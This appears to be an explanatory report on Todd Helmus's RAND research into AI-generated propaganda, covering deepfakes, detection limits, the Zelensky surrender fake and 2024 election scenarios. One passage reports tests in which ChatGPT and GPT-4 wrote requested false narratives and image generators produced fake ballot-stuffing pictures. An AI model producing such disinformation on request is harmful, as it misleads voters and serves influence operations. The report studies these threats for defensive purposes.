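# Todd Helmus on how serious a security threat AI-generated propaganda is

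## Todd Helmus's earlier propaganda research and the terms of the debate

Propaganda is communication that aims to push an audience toward a political view or action. Propagandists can now use generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, usually from a written request, to write partisan posts, clone a politician's voice or put a candidate's face on someone else's body. Experts disagree about how much this adds to a long-standing danger. Todd Helmus, a behavioral scientist at RAND, a nonprofit US policy research organization, wrote and spoke about the question between 2022 and 2024. He regarded AI-made propaganda as a growing threat, but gave practical reasons why the most feared kind, the convincing fake video, would be hard to use well. He had already spent years studying propaganda made without AI.

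Much of the debate concerns disinformation, which is false information that someone spreads on purpose, often covertly, to influence opinion. (Misinformation is false information regardless of intent.) Georgetown University's *Breaking the Cycle*, a strategy for countering foreign influence, defines disinformation more narrowly, requiring an intent to cause harm. An influence operation is an organized effort, often by a state and often hidden, to shape what a target audience believes or does. A current example is the Russian campaign Storm-1516. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that it has spread fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and that Clemson University researchers followed those stories from social media into Google searches. The stories are disinformation, and the campaign is an influence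 operation. An influence operation can also use true statements or plain opinions, if it deceives the audience about who is speaking.

Helmus holds a doctorate in clinical psychology and specializes in disinformation and violent extremism. His McCain Institute biography, *Dr. Todd Helmus*, lists consulting work for the US Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, a professorship at RAND's graduate school, and deployments as an analyst to American commands in Iraq and Afghanistan. In April 2024, when he was a senior behavioral scientist at RAND, he commented on interviews about political violence in RAND's *Some Veterans Who Express Extremist Ideologies Had Negative Experience During Service* (2024). He warned that survey answers alone may not predict what people later do, a caution that also applies to some of his own propaganda research.

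### Propaganda before generative AI

In *Russian Social Media Influence* (2018), Helmus, Bodine-Baron and colleagues examined Russian activity in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ukraine, Moldova and Belarus. They concluded that the Russian government wanted to divide Russian speakers in these countries from their governments, NATO and the European Union, and that in countries farther away it sought to cause policy paralysis by sowing confusion and eroding trust in institutions. The key findings, reprinted in *Summary of the RAND Corporation Report*, include a rough measure of the Twitter audience, with about 41,000 users who both consumed and spread pro-Russian, anti-Ukrainian propaganda and nearly 39,000 in an opposing community of Ukrainian activists.

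The methods relied on volume. In the news release from RAND (2018), co-author Elizabeth Bodine-Baron said that at critical moments Russia could flood news websites with tens of thousands of comments a day. Using fake accounts to make such comments look like grassroots opinion is called astroturfing. The researchers advised Western governments to track, block and tag Russian propaganda faster, to offer Russian speakers other television and social media, and to train local journalists. They also warned that heavy-handed anti-Russian messages could backfire where people already distrusted Western propaganda. Helmus presented the work to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on August 1, 2018, in testimony also titled *Russian Social Media Influence*.

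Two years later, RAND's *Coordinated Efforts on Twitter to Interfere in the U.S. Presidential Election* (2020) described similar tactics on American social media. The researchers found trolls, which were fake personas that spread hyper-partisan themes, and super-connectors, which were highly networked accounts. They could not attribute the activity to a specific government, though it matched Russia's habits and served its interests. At a 2021 National Press Foundation briefing, Helmus described a "terribly executed" Russian attempt to get European influencers to promote anti-vaccine content.

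Counts of accounts and comments measure propagandists' activity but not its effect on audiences. Helmus studied that effect with James Marrone, Marek Posard and Danielle Schlang in RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020). They ran a randomized controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to see different versions of the material. It was among the first such trials to use actual Russian propaganda.

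ScienceAlert reported that more than 1,500 Facebook users from both sides of American politics took part. They rated real and false news headlines and Russian memes. The researchers hid the source in some cases and labeled it in others. They also tested a short video on media literacy, the skill of judging whether information is trustworthy. Participants then said whether they would "like" or share each post.

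The memes produced strong emotional reactions that split along party lines. People who reacted very positively to a meme were more likely to say they would like or share it. Helmus and his co-authors concluded that Russian propaganda works "at least partially" as its makers intend, because it provokes partisan responses that may deepen divisions in American society.

The remedies had more uneven results. Telling people that a meme came from Russia made them less likely to respond warmly to content that suited their politics. But across the whole sample, the label's only statistically significant effect on liking or sharing was to reduce likes for Russian content with a pro-American message. The effects were larger among the Partisan Left, which the researchers defined as left-leaning readers of the New York Times, and the Partisan Right, which got its news from Fox News or outlets further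 to the right. Both groups reacted less emotionally and gave fewer likes once they knew the source. Posard suggested a reason at the 2021 briefing, saying that partisans are happy to attack the other side but "just do not want Russia or China to tell them to hate."

The evidence for the video is weaker. The RAND team reported that the video reduced likes for pro-American and right-leaning Russian content among the Partisan Right. IREX, the nonprofit partner whose media literacy messages the team tested, reported a broader effect, with partisans on both left and right 8 to 17 percent less likely to like a Russian meme after less than two minutes of exposure. ScienceAlert, by contrast, reported no such effect of the video on left-leaning users. RAND's narrower finding is safer to rely on because IREX was describing the success of its own materials. There is also reason to be cautious about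 all the group results, because the more subgroups researchers compare, the more likely one will show an effect by chance.

A label also requires someone to know where a post came from. The RAND team said it was hard to judge how feasible this would be, and suggested a browser plug-in that would identify state-sponsored content, or general warnings that foreign governments spread such material. They also proposed testing "inoculation", which means showing people a weakened example of a propaganda meme with directions for refuting it.

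It is unclear how well the trial's results reflect real political effects. It measured what people said they would do with a post just after seeing it, not whether their opinions or votes changed. Real campaigns may also reach people whose views are unlikely to change. Bail, Guay and colleagues, in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact on the Political Attitudes*, found that the Americans who interacted with Russian trolls on Twitter in 2017 were already highly polarized. A strong reaction from such a person may reflect a conviction they held before seeing the meme.

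Even with those limits, the trial matters for any judgment about AI. Russian operators got these reactions with simple memes, so propaganda does not need realistic fakery to provoke people. AI could still make such material cheaper, more plentiful or more convincing, but the right comparison is with what crude methods already achieve. The most promising remedy in the trial was to tell people who was behind a message, rather than to help them spot fakes, and that information would be just as relevant if a machine had written the message.

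### Deepfakes, shallow fakes and doubt

A deepfake is a video, recording or image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Trust and Safety* (2026) reports that days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the eventual winner withdrawing from the race, with fake footage of national broadcasters confirming it.

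A shallow fake is a deceptive video made without AI, by cutting, slowing or selectively editing real footage. In the best-known example, someone slowed footage of an interview with Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to be drunk and slurring her words. Helmus (2022) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* that the clip went viral among politically conservative audiences and that Facebook refused to remove it. A video like this can succeed without being realistic because it appeals to viewers by confirming what they already think of the target. The same was probably true of many of the Russian memes.

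Fakes can do damage even when nobody believes them. If people know that software can fabricate a recording, a politician who was recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes, so warning people about them can increase it.

Helmus placed these risks within what RAND calls truth decay, the declining role of facts and analysis in public life. His colleagues Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich set out the idea in 2018 and identified four trends:

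- People increasingly disagree about facts and about how to interpret data.
- The line between opinion and fact is blurring.
- Opinion and personal experience are growing in volume, and so in influence, relative to fact.
- Trust in formerly respected sources of factual information is falling.

An example of the third trend is a parent who gives a stranger's story about a vaccine injury more weight than a large safety study. Helmus worried that if the trends continued, people would become increasingly susceptible to deepfakes.

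### How the software works

In 2022 Helmus traced deepfake video to the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers) that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real images and the generator's output, and for each one it computes a probability that the image is real. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Goodfellow and his colleagues expressed the contest as a single quantity that one network's training pushes up and the other's pushes down:

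min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is random noise, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, D is the discriminator's probability that an image is real, and E is the average over many examples. The sum is high when the discriminator assigns probabilities near 1 to real images and near 0 to fakes. If the generator's images matched the real ones perfectly, the best possible discriminator would assign every image a probability of one half.

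Face-swap software has to replace an actor's face with the target's in each frame while keeping the same pose, expression and lighting. The makers first collect footage of the target, then train the model on it until the output looks like that person from many angles, and finally run the actor's performance through the model frame by frame. Many face-swap programs do the conversion with another kind of network, an autoencoder, and use a discriminator to sharpen the result. Helmus's main example was a series of TikTok videos from 2021 that appeared to show Tom Cruise. They required many hours of real Cruise footage, two months of training and a skilled impersonator, and the makers then checked the finished frames for flaws such as unnatural eye movements. Because the model was trained for one face, faking a different person with the same method would have required gathering new footage and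 training again.

Text generators remove that step. A large language model, or LLM, learns from an enormous body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, and it composes text by making such predictions repeatedly. The developer pays for this training once. After that, a user can change the subject, tone or political slant by changing the prompt, or written request. In September 2020 the Guardian gave GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, an introductory paragraph and a request for a short op-ed of around 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. The model produced eight essays without any new training for the topic, and the newspaper's editors cut and spliced them into one article.

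Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E also work from prompts. They learn from large numbers of captioned pictures, then build a new picture to fit the user's description. In a November 2022 talk for SMA, a US Defense Department program, Helmus said that DALL-E could create convincing images from simple text commands, while high-quality deepfakes cost thousands of dollars and took months to make, according to SMA's summary (2022). The cheap tools produced only text and still images, so a propagandist who wanted a convincing video of a particular politician speaking still had to use the slower process.

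### The deepfake that did not come in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, some commentators were confident that a deepfake video would target the vote and might upend it, but none did. Helmus noted this failed prediction in the introduction to his July 2022 paper on deepfakes, but he did not think it settled whether deepfakes would threaten later elections. The technology had already seriously harmed the many women targeted by AI-enabled pornography sites, though its potential to cause havoc in American elections was still unrealized.

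## The 2022 assessment, in which deepfakes are dangerous but hard to use well

Helmus set out his main argument about deepfakes in the July 2022 RAND paper, a primer for policymakers. He reviewed the published research and consulted 12 leading experts on disinformation. He thought deepfakes could seriously damage elections and public trust, but gave six reasons why propagandists would struggle to use high-quality fake video. He expected these obstacles to weaken as the technology improved.

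### The expected harms

Helmus listed four harms that deepfakes might cause, taken from Christoffer Waldemarsson's 2020 work on the subject. A fake video of a candidate in a sexual act, released on the eve of a close election, might change the result. Partisan deepfakes might deepen social divisions by giving people more material attacking the other side. Fake footage of a violent police officer, or of a judge plotting to get around the courts, might reduce trust in institutions. Deepfakes might also undermine journalism through the liar's dividend, which lets people dismiss real recordings as fake. Helmus noted that politicians were doing this before deepfakes became a serious concern, as when Donald Trump began calling the *Access Hollywood* tape of his own remarks fake.

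He thought the consequences could be worse in developing countries, some of which have lower literacy, more fragile democracies and more ethnic conflict. False information had already contributed to the slaughter of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar and to violence in India and Ethiopia. Users in developing countries also had less protection, with Facebook reportedly spending only 13 percent of its content-moderation budget on users outside the United States.

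Women faced a particular danger from software that could put their faces into pornography. Helmus treated this as a security problem as well as a form of abuse, since an adversary could use such videos to embarrass or exploit candidates, journalists or intelligence operatives. A Russian-backed campaign had already doctored pornographic photographs to show the face of Svitlana Zalishchuk, a Ukrainian member of parliament.

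Much of this evidence concerns older kinds of deception. It shows that false material can feed violence or smear a politician, but not that AI would make the damage worse. Apart from pornography, the clearest AI cases in the primer were less spectacular than a fake speech by a president. In one, the head of a British energy firm wired €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier after a caller, allegedly using a cloned voice, imitated his boss. In another, a state-run espionage operation created a LinkedIn profile for a "Katie Jones", with a face that experts believed was computer-generated. Her contacts included an official in the Trump administration. A generated face is useful to spies because a reverse image search cannot find an original photograph. Neither scheme needed a convincing video, so most of the six limits did not apply.

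### The six limits

Helmus drew most of the limits from *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment*, a July 2020 report by Tim Hwang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They fall into two groups, although Helmus did not divide them this way. The skill, time and data required limit who can make a good deepfake. Competition from cheaper fakes, the value of surprise and the risk of getting caught affect whether making one is worthwhile.

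The Tom Cruise videos show how demanding production was in 2021. The makers needed two months of training, a skilled impersonator and two Nvidia RTX 8000 graphics processors, which cost upward of $5,795 each, or about $11,600 for the pair. That price would deter many amateurs but no government. Hwang likewise concluded that even moderately resourced campaigns could get the ingredients for a custom deepfake. But Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, suggested that perhaps only a few dozen people in the world had the talent to make a truly convincing one.

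Months of preparation also make it hard to exploit a sudden opportunity. Events may make the planned story out of date, and foreign intelligence agencies have time to discover the project. The long preparation matters less for an election, because the propagandist knows the date in advance. In his November 2022 talk for SMA, Helmus said that a high-quality deepfake might have a strong impact on an election if its makers planned it at least two months ahead.

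Obscure people were harder to fake well than famous ones because a high-quality fake required "many thousands" of images of the target. A forger could easily collect these for a president, but not for an intelligence agent.

Even a propagandist who could make such a video might not bother, because a shallow fake like the slowed Pelosi clip costs almost nothing and can be just as effective. In Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022), Matthew Stamm, a Drexel University engineer who has worked on detecting fake media for about 15 years, agreed that outstanding deepfakes were costly but was unsure how much quality mattered to their effect. If quality matters little, propagandists have less reason to make excellent deepfakes. But a cheap, flawed deepfake might also be good enough, in which case the difficulty of making an excellent one offers little protection.

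Another limit is that a custom deepfake model is most valuable before it is used, like a "zero-day" flaw in computer security, which defenders do not yet know about or cannot yet fix. Detection tools are trained on known fakes, which do not include the new model's output. Once a propagandist uses the model, developers can start training the tools on its output. Hwang therefore expected propagandists to save such a model for a key moment, such as the week before an election. The best fakes would then be rare, but they would appear when they could do the most harm.

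Finally, Helmus thought investigators would probably catch whoever was behind a major deepfake, and that the culprit could then face international pressure or economic sanctions. He pointed to the cost, time and technical ability that such a video required, presumably because these limit who could have made it.

He called all these factors "relatively time-bound" and predicted that people would one day make highly realistic deepfakes with a smartphone app. The production limits weakened quickly. The Washington Times (2023) reported US agencies' warning that people with little or no technical expertise could now make deepfakes in a fraction of the days or weeks that sophisticated fakes used to take. The Center for Internet Security's *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes tools for making highly realistic fakes as widely accessible.

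The strategic limits may last longer, since better software does not remove a government's reasons to avoid exposure. But they partly depend on how hard deepfakes are to make. Helmus expected the risk of getting caught to fall as more people became able to make convincing ones. And once deepfakes cost as little as shallow fakes, propagandists no longer save money by using the cruder method.

### Detection and attribution

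Helmus described detection as an arms race "decidedly in favor of those creating the deepfake content." In 2018 researchers showed that people in deepfake videos did not blink at the same rate as real people. Within weeks, deepfake makers had corrected the flaw. Forgers can learn what to fix from a published detection method. If they have a GAN, they can also use the detector as the discriminator, so that the generator trains directly against it.

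Helmus also cited an argument by his RAND colleague Christian Johnson that there is a mathematical limit to how well any detector can distinguish real images from synthetic ones. If half the videos in a test are real, a standard result in statistics puts the highest possible accuracy at

(1 + d) / 2

Here d is the total variation distance, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the statistical patterns of real and fake videos differ. If the patterns do not overlap, d is 1 and a perfect detector is possible. If the forger reproduces the patterns of real video exactly, d is 0 and the best detector does no better than random guessing.

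Helmus connected this limit to a Facebook competition in which more than 2,000 entrants developed deepfake detectors. The detectors were 82 percent accurate on a public set of videos but only 65 percent on real-world examples the entrants had not seen. The gap is better evidence of a more ordinary problem, that detectors learn the quirks of familiar fakes and do worse when those quirks change. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Deep Fake One Sheet* (2025) describes the same weakness in detectors trained on older techniques.

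Hwang was more optimistic. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* attributes to him the view that detection improves as people make more deepfakes, and in his 2020 report he judged that detection could keep crude ones "largely at bay". He recommended distributing detection tools widely, but Helmus wanted the government to explore restricting access to the best detectors so that forgers could not practice against them. Wide release helps forgers improve, while restriction may leave small newsrooms without the tools they need.

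Even if detection favors the forger, investigators could still catch the culprit, as Helmus expected, because identifying a fake's author is a different task from spotting the fake. Sometimes the person in the video can expose it with a quick denial, or a journalist can find the original footage. To identify the author, investigators have to trace the accounts that spread the video, the computers behind them or the people who paid for it. They could do this even if every automated detector had failed, but someone would first have to suspect that the video was fake.

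Helmus made five recommendations. He advised the United States to run wargames on how adversaries decide whether to use deepfakes, and to collect intelligence on their plans. He wanted more investment in detection, including a shared "zoo" of known deepfakes and "radioactive" training data, which leaves an identifiable mark on any model trained on it. He also supported media literacy education, better open-source tools for journalists, and wider use of provenance, a verifiable record of a file's origin and edits. He did not recommend criminal laws against deepfakes. Texas had banned distributing deepfakes intended to influence an election within 30 days of the vote, but Helmus noted that such laws give limited protection against foreign forgers and might violate the right to free speech.

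### The Zelensky surrender video

Four months before the primer came out, someone used a deepfake during a war. Helmus did not discuss the episode in the primer, but it is a useful test of his argument.

On March 2, 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communication warned that its enemies might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky announcing surrender (Wired, *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be*, 2022). "This will not be a real video", the center wrote on Facebook (quoted in The Decoder).

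The video appeared two weeks later, on March 16. Hackers put it on the website of the broadcaster Ukraine 24 and ran a similar message in the ticker of its live broadcast, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*. For about a minute, a figure resembling Zelensky told soldiers to lay down their arms. The lip movements were passable, but viewers noticed that the accent was wrong and that the head and voice did not seem authentic. Hetzner and Kahn described the president's head as "planted crudely on a pale, motionless body."

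Minutes after the station posted about the hack, Zelensky released his own video and called the fake a childish provocation, according to a Wired report that Mind Matters (2022) reprinted in part. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake, but it kept spreading on Russian social media.

It is unclear whether the video persuaded anyone. *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, reports that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels admitted the video was fake but bragged that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender. This is weak evidence because the channels had a reason to exaggerate. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told NPR that the early warning and Zelensky's quick response had helped slow the video's spread in the West.

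Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that the fake would lead some viewers to question Zelensky's real broadcasts. Russian outlets, including the state news agency TASS, later circulated claims that a genuine video of Zelensky near the front was either an old recording or a deepfake, according to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fakes about Zelensky’s visit to Kupiansk*.

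### What Helmus learned in Ukraine

Helmus and Khrystyna Holynska briefly mentioned the surrender video in a later RAND study, *Ukrainian Resistance to Russian Disinformation* (2024), calling it "poorly crafted". For the study, they interviewed people from the government, the military and civil society in Kyiv in October 2023, and also spoke to outside experts and US military personnel. Deepfakes were a small part of the Russian campaign they described. Russia also used text messages to soldiers, forgeries, fake news videos and especially Telegram, a lightly moderated platform that regularly reached 72 percent of Ukrainians in 2023.

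The study's other deepfake showed General Valery Zaluzhny, then commander of Ukraine's armed forces, appearing to start a mutiny. Kyiv Post reported that it appeared on the Telegram channel Radio Trukha on the evening of November 7, 2023. According to Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster*, the fake general accused Zelensky of killing Zaluzhny's assistant and ordering Zaluzhny's murder, and called on people to take up arms.

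The forgers exploited an existing rumor. Earlier that month, people had begun speculating about tensions between the two men, and on November 7 a member of parliament claimed to have inside information about discussions of Zaluzhny's dismissal. Pro-Russian channels quickly spread the claim, according to Detector Media, a Ukrainian media monitoring group. The government's Center for Countering Disinformation exposed the deepfake the next day. On November 7, it had predicted such operations, StopFake reported.

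Helmus and Holynska recommended this kind of advance warning, known as prebunking. Their main example was from early 2022, when the US released intelligence about a Russian plan to stage and film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. Russia reportedly abandoned the plan. The warning about a surrender deepfake is another example, although they did not cite it. A specific warning requires knowing something about what the adversary will do next, and a representative of the Ukrainian center told them that prebunking was harder than correcting false claims afterward.

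Helmus and Holynska also credited Ukraine's many independent fact-checking and media groups, several of which started around the time of Russia's 2014 invasion of Crimea. The groups often duplicated each other's work, but Helmus and Holynska thought this redundancy could speed up responses to damaging stories. Public trust in the government also rose sharply after the 2022 invasion, so people were inclined to believe Zelensky's denial. A candidate in a polarized election may not have that advantage.

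Helmus and Holynska could not establish how much each of these measures contributed. They warned that the outcomes of such broad efforts are hard to assess scientifically, and that many of their interviewees were closely involved in the work they were judging. Fact-checking groups could often measure only how many people had seen or reacted to a correction.

### The six limits in practice

Applying the six limits to these videos, which neither Helmus nor Holynska did, suggests that lack of skill was the most important constraint in March 2022. The attackers could break into a broadcaster's systems, but as Hetzner and Kahn pointed out, hacking skills do not transfer directly to making deepfakes.

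Time was less of an obstacle than the Tom Cruise example suggests. Information Age reported that fact-checkers had traced the surrender video to images from press conferences on February 24 and March 3, so its makers finished it within 13 days of the second. Haste may help explain the poor quality. Forgers can also save time by adapting existing footage. After reports of Zaluzhny's resignation, Russian channels circulated another fake call for a coup. RBC-Ukraine reported that its makers had used AI to alter a genuine address, changing the colors and blurring the background.

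Zelensky and Zaluzhny appeared on camera often, so there was enough footage to make deepfakes of them. Some fakes do not need footage of a known person. UNN's *russian deepfake* describes a fabricated appeal in which supposed Ukrainian servicemen called for the overthrow of the government. Viewers had no real soldiers to compare them with, and no famous person could deny making the appeal.

Cruder methods also remained useful. The ticker on Ukraine 24 showed the surrender message as plain text on live television. Ukrinform's *Fake video* describes a later case in which propagandists put false audio over real footage of Zelensky so that he seemed to order a withdrawal from the town of Avdiivka.

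The surrender video came at a moment of great uncertainty, which is when Hwang had predicted the best fakes would appear. But it was too crude to benefit from a new model's ability to evade detection, and Ukraine had already told people what to expect.

The risk of punishment was probably the weakest deterrent. If the Russian government was responsible, it was already at war and under heavy sanctions, so exposure would have done it little further harm. The video was recognized as fake, but it was still unclear who had made it when Michigan Public published its account. A government at peace would have more to lose, but it could also wait for better tools, and poor quality was a major reason this video failed.

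## How his emphasis changed after ChatGPT and image generators

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, at the end of November 2022, four months after Helmus's primer on deepfakes. The primer covered computer-generated faces and cloned voices, but its main argument concerned video that took months to make. By spring 2023, Helmus was paying more attention to text and still images, which anyone could produce instantly. He still thought convincing fake video was hard to make and that a foreign government would face consequences for using it.

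### The March 2023 interview

Helmus explained his thinking to Sajjan Gohel on the podcast NATO DEEP Dive. The transcript is undated, but the interview probably took place on March 21 or 22, 2023, because Helmus said that fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest had spread "yesterday". Trump had announced on March 18 that he expected to be arrested the following Tuesday (Rizzuto, *AI Propaganda Will Be Effective and Easily Accessible*, 2023), and Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative outlet Bellingcat, posted the best-known fakes early that week.

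Higgins had typed prompts such as "Donald Trump falling down while being arrested" into Midjourney, an image generator that cost him $30 a month. The Tom Cruise videos, by contrast, had taken months to make. Higgins made clear that his pictures were fake and thought perhaps five people would retweet them. Two days later his posts had nearly 5 million views, according to the Press Herald.

The pictures also appeared while people were waiting for news of an indictment. Rizzuto describes this wait as an information void, in which the images titillated Trump's opponents and enraged many of his supporters. Forgers had once found it hard to exploit sudden events because fakes took time to make, but image generators had removed most of that delay. Fortune (2023) reported that in the same days people were sharing fake pictures of Vladimir Putin in a prison cell, after the International Criminal Court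 issued a warrant for his arrest.

Helmus told Gohel that text generators could already write believable posts and that image generators were "good to go right now". He expected propagandists' use of generated images to explode within weeks or months. He said face-swap video was further behind, because a highly believable video still took at least two months of hard work.

The fourth technology was the synthetic presenter, a computer-generated person who reads a script. Helmus's example was Synthesia, whose software lets companies choose an avatar, a language and a background to make training videos without an actor. China had used it to create an anchorman for fake news programs on YouTube, and Venezuela was also using synthetic presenters. Helmus thought they looked "pretty fake" because their head movements and tone of voice were wrong. Their main advantage was costing less than an actor,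 but he expected the technology to improve until users could easily fake well-known people.

His two-month estimate applied only to highly believable video. At a conservative conference that same month, the far-right activist Jack Posobiec said he had made a deepfake "this week", which seemed to show President Biden announcing a military draft. Posobiec had presented it as a preview of things to come, and Twitter labeled it a deepfake, but he said it got "a little bit of attention".

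He also recognized that many people do not look closely. He thought image generators would "definitely" fool people and that even the stiff synthetic presenters might deceive inattentive viewers. The only flaw he mentioned in the Trump pictures was that, in one of them, Trump was running too fast for a man in his seventies.

Higgins found that image generators still drew less famous people less accurately, which he attributed to the training data. When he asked Midjourney for an image of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious-disease official, laughing with the financier George Soros, it merged the two men into one. The shortage of source material that Helmus had described in 2022 therefore still gave less famous people some protection.

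### What propagandists stood to gain

Helmus saw three advantages for propagandists. First, China might lack enough people who could write convincing English, but ChatGPT would let its operators produce posts that sounded American. Second, anyone running fake accounts could now easily make untraceable profile pictures, like the one on the "Katie Jones" account. Third, a propagandist could now illustrate almost any claim, and Helmus thought any competent one would be wise to do so.

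Two of these gains help hide a message's source, which matters because partisans in the 2020 RAND trial reacted less warmly to Russian memes once they knew who made them. Better English removes a clue that might have made readers suspicious, though it does not make a message more persuasive in itself.

Earlier in the interview, Helmus credited Ukraine's success on social media to soldiers and civilians who posted about their own lives, including a journalist who live-tweeted air raid alerts in Kyiv. He cited surveys in which people trusted "someone just like me" more than governments or corporations, and he wanted the US military to train its own personnel to post in the same way. He did not connect this to AI, but a fake account with an original face and natural English could exploit the same trust, at least until someone exposed the account.

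### Domestic and foreign actors

When Gohel asked whether hostile states would use deepfakes to derail politicians, Helmus answered "it depends" and distinguished foreign actors from domestic ones. He thought domestic actors were almost guaranteed to use fake content against their opponents because American politics was so partisan. Posobiec had already done so, without hiding that he was responsible.

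Helmus thought a foreign state's decision to use a deepfake would depend on the target and the likely consequences. In his worst case, Russia would release a highly believable deepfake of Biden two days before the 2024 election, Biden would lose support, and his opponent would win. He thought, as he had in 2022, that investigators would probably catch the culprit and that the government responsible would then face political or diplomatic consequences. He added that the United States could influence adversaries' choices by making those consequences clear beforehand.

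This argument applies best to a single spectacular fake. A video that might have decided a presidential election would attract intense investigation and pressure to retaliate, while a few thousand fluent posts with generated profile pictures probably would not, even if investigators traced them. The consequences of exposure might therefore deter the attack Helmus feared most but do little to discourage the cheap methods he considered ready for use.

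### Regulation and autonomous campaigns

Helmus still doubted that US law could stop AI-generated propaganda. A few states had passed laws, but he did not think anyone had used them yet, and he would "probably not bet on" them surviving a free-speech challenge. He saw more value in self-regulation by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, separately or as a group. But people with decent engineering experience could already build tools like theirs from available code, and some of those people would not care about safety.

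The response to Higgins's pictures showed that self-regulation was uneven. Midjourney locked him out of its server without explanation. On Instagram, fact-checkers attached a warning to one of the images, but Facebook took no action when a user with three times as many followers shared another as news of a real arrest.

Toward the end of the interview, Helmus said he thought "the big concern" in the future would be someone combining AI tools into a system that ran a whole campaign by itself. Separate tools could already make text, images and video, but people still had to decide what to post and run the accounts. With a combined system, "you just need one computer to manage all your social media accounts," he said, so an operator could keep adding accounts.

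At present, a propagandist who wants to run twice as many accounts needs roughly twice as many people, unless each person runs more. With the system Helmus imagined, the main extra cost would be computing. That would greatly change the high-volume Russian methods he had studied in 2018.

Helmus did not think the technology could run accounts on its own yet, because even human operators struggled to run a few without getting caught. He expected at least some of the work to become autonomous but did not say when. Automation would not necessarily prevent detection, since accounts controlled by one machine might behave alike, which could make them easier for a platform to find.

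### The April 2024 election paper

RAND published two papers on these subjects in April 2024. One, *The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology*, considers how several threats might combine in a "perfect storm". Marek Posard, a military sociologist, was the lead author, and Helmus, Michelle Woods and Bilva Chandra were co-authors. They wrote most of it around October 2023 for the US Department of Homeland Security. Because it is joint work, it is weaker evidence of Helmus's personal view than the interview, though much of the reasoning is the same.

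The paper names three ways AI could help propagandists. AI gives them new capabilities, such as producing realistic images, audio and video that could make disinformation more persuasive. It lets them work at scale, because LLMs can quickly draft enough posts and articles for a large campaign. It also helps them hide a message's source, especially if they work for a government with few fluent English speakers who know American culture.

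To show how easily LLMs produce falsehoods, Posard and colleagues cited tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of websites. NewsGuard asked a free version of ChatGPT to write 100 false narratives from its catalog, on subjects such as COVID-19 and school shootings. ChatGPT wrote 80 of them. Several months later, the newer GPT-4 wrote all 100, without any disclaimer that the information was false. The technology company Logically ran a similar test on three leading image generators, which accepted more than 85 percent of prompts for fake evidence, including pictures of people stuffing ballot boxes. The pictures were low quality.

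These tests measure whether a system will carry out a harmful request, not whether anyone would believe the result or whether a propagandist could get it in front of voters. For evidence on persuasion, the paper relied on early studies of GPT-3, including an experiment by Georgetown and Stanford researchers. In another study, participants were 3 percent less likely to recognize a tweet as false if GPT-3 had written it, a small difference.

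The paper predicted that, without significant regulation by government or industry, the 2024 election "will almost certainly not be spared". This was a safe forecast, because it meant only that people would use AI to spread falsehoods about the election, and they were already doing so in the primaries. In June 2023, Ron DeSantis's campaign had shared apparently AI-generated pictures of Trump embracing Fauci, whom many on the right disliked. The forecast did not include an estimate of how many votes such material would change.

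Posard and colleagues illustrated the damage they had in mind with two fictional scenarios. They wrote the scenarios for election officials' exercises and cautioned that these were not predictions.

In the first, supporters of a challenger already suspect that the incumbent will steal the election. Russian intelligence releases emails stolen from the incumbent's campaign, along with a few forgeries that seem to show staff planning to manipulate results. Russian trolls then use ChatGPT to write American-sounding tweets insisting that all the emails are real. Iranian hackers delete about 20 percent of the challenger's voters from registration records in Ohio and Pennsylvania. On Election Day, poll workers tell some of those voters that they are not on the rolls and offer them provisional ballots, which officials will check later. Fake accounts and real supporters claim fraud. A grainy video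 of workers throwing away ballots goes viral, followed by still pictures and supposed eyewitness accounts.

In the second scenario, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, shuts down water utilities days before the vote in districts that favor the incumbent in two swing states. By the time many residents leave, it is too late to request mail ballots. Officials open extra polling places and let displaced voters cast provisional ballots elsewhere in their state. Thousands of accounts then share an AI-generated recording in which the president, governors and emergency officials seem to discuss collecting the ballots of people who do not turn up. Experts trace many of the posts to foreign sources, including Russia and China. The incumbent narrowly wins, and several states try to submit alternative electors before Congress certifies the result.

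AI worsens both crises but doesn't start either. The Iranian hackers' work on the voter rolls would cause confusion even without AI-generated images. In the second scenario, domestic activists make the clearest attempt to stop people from voting by delivering paper flyers to homes with the false news that officials have postponed the election by a week.

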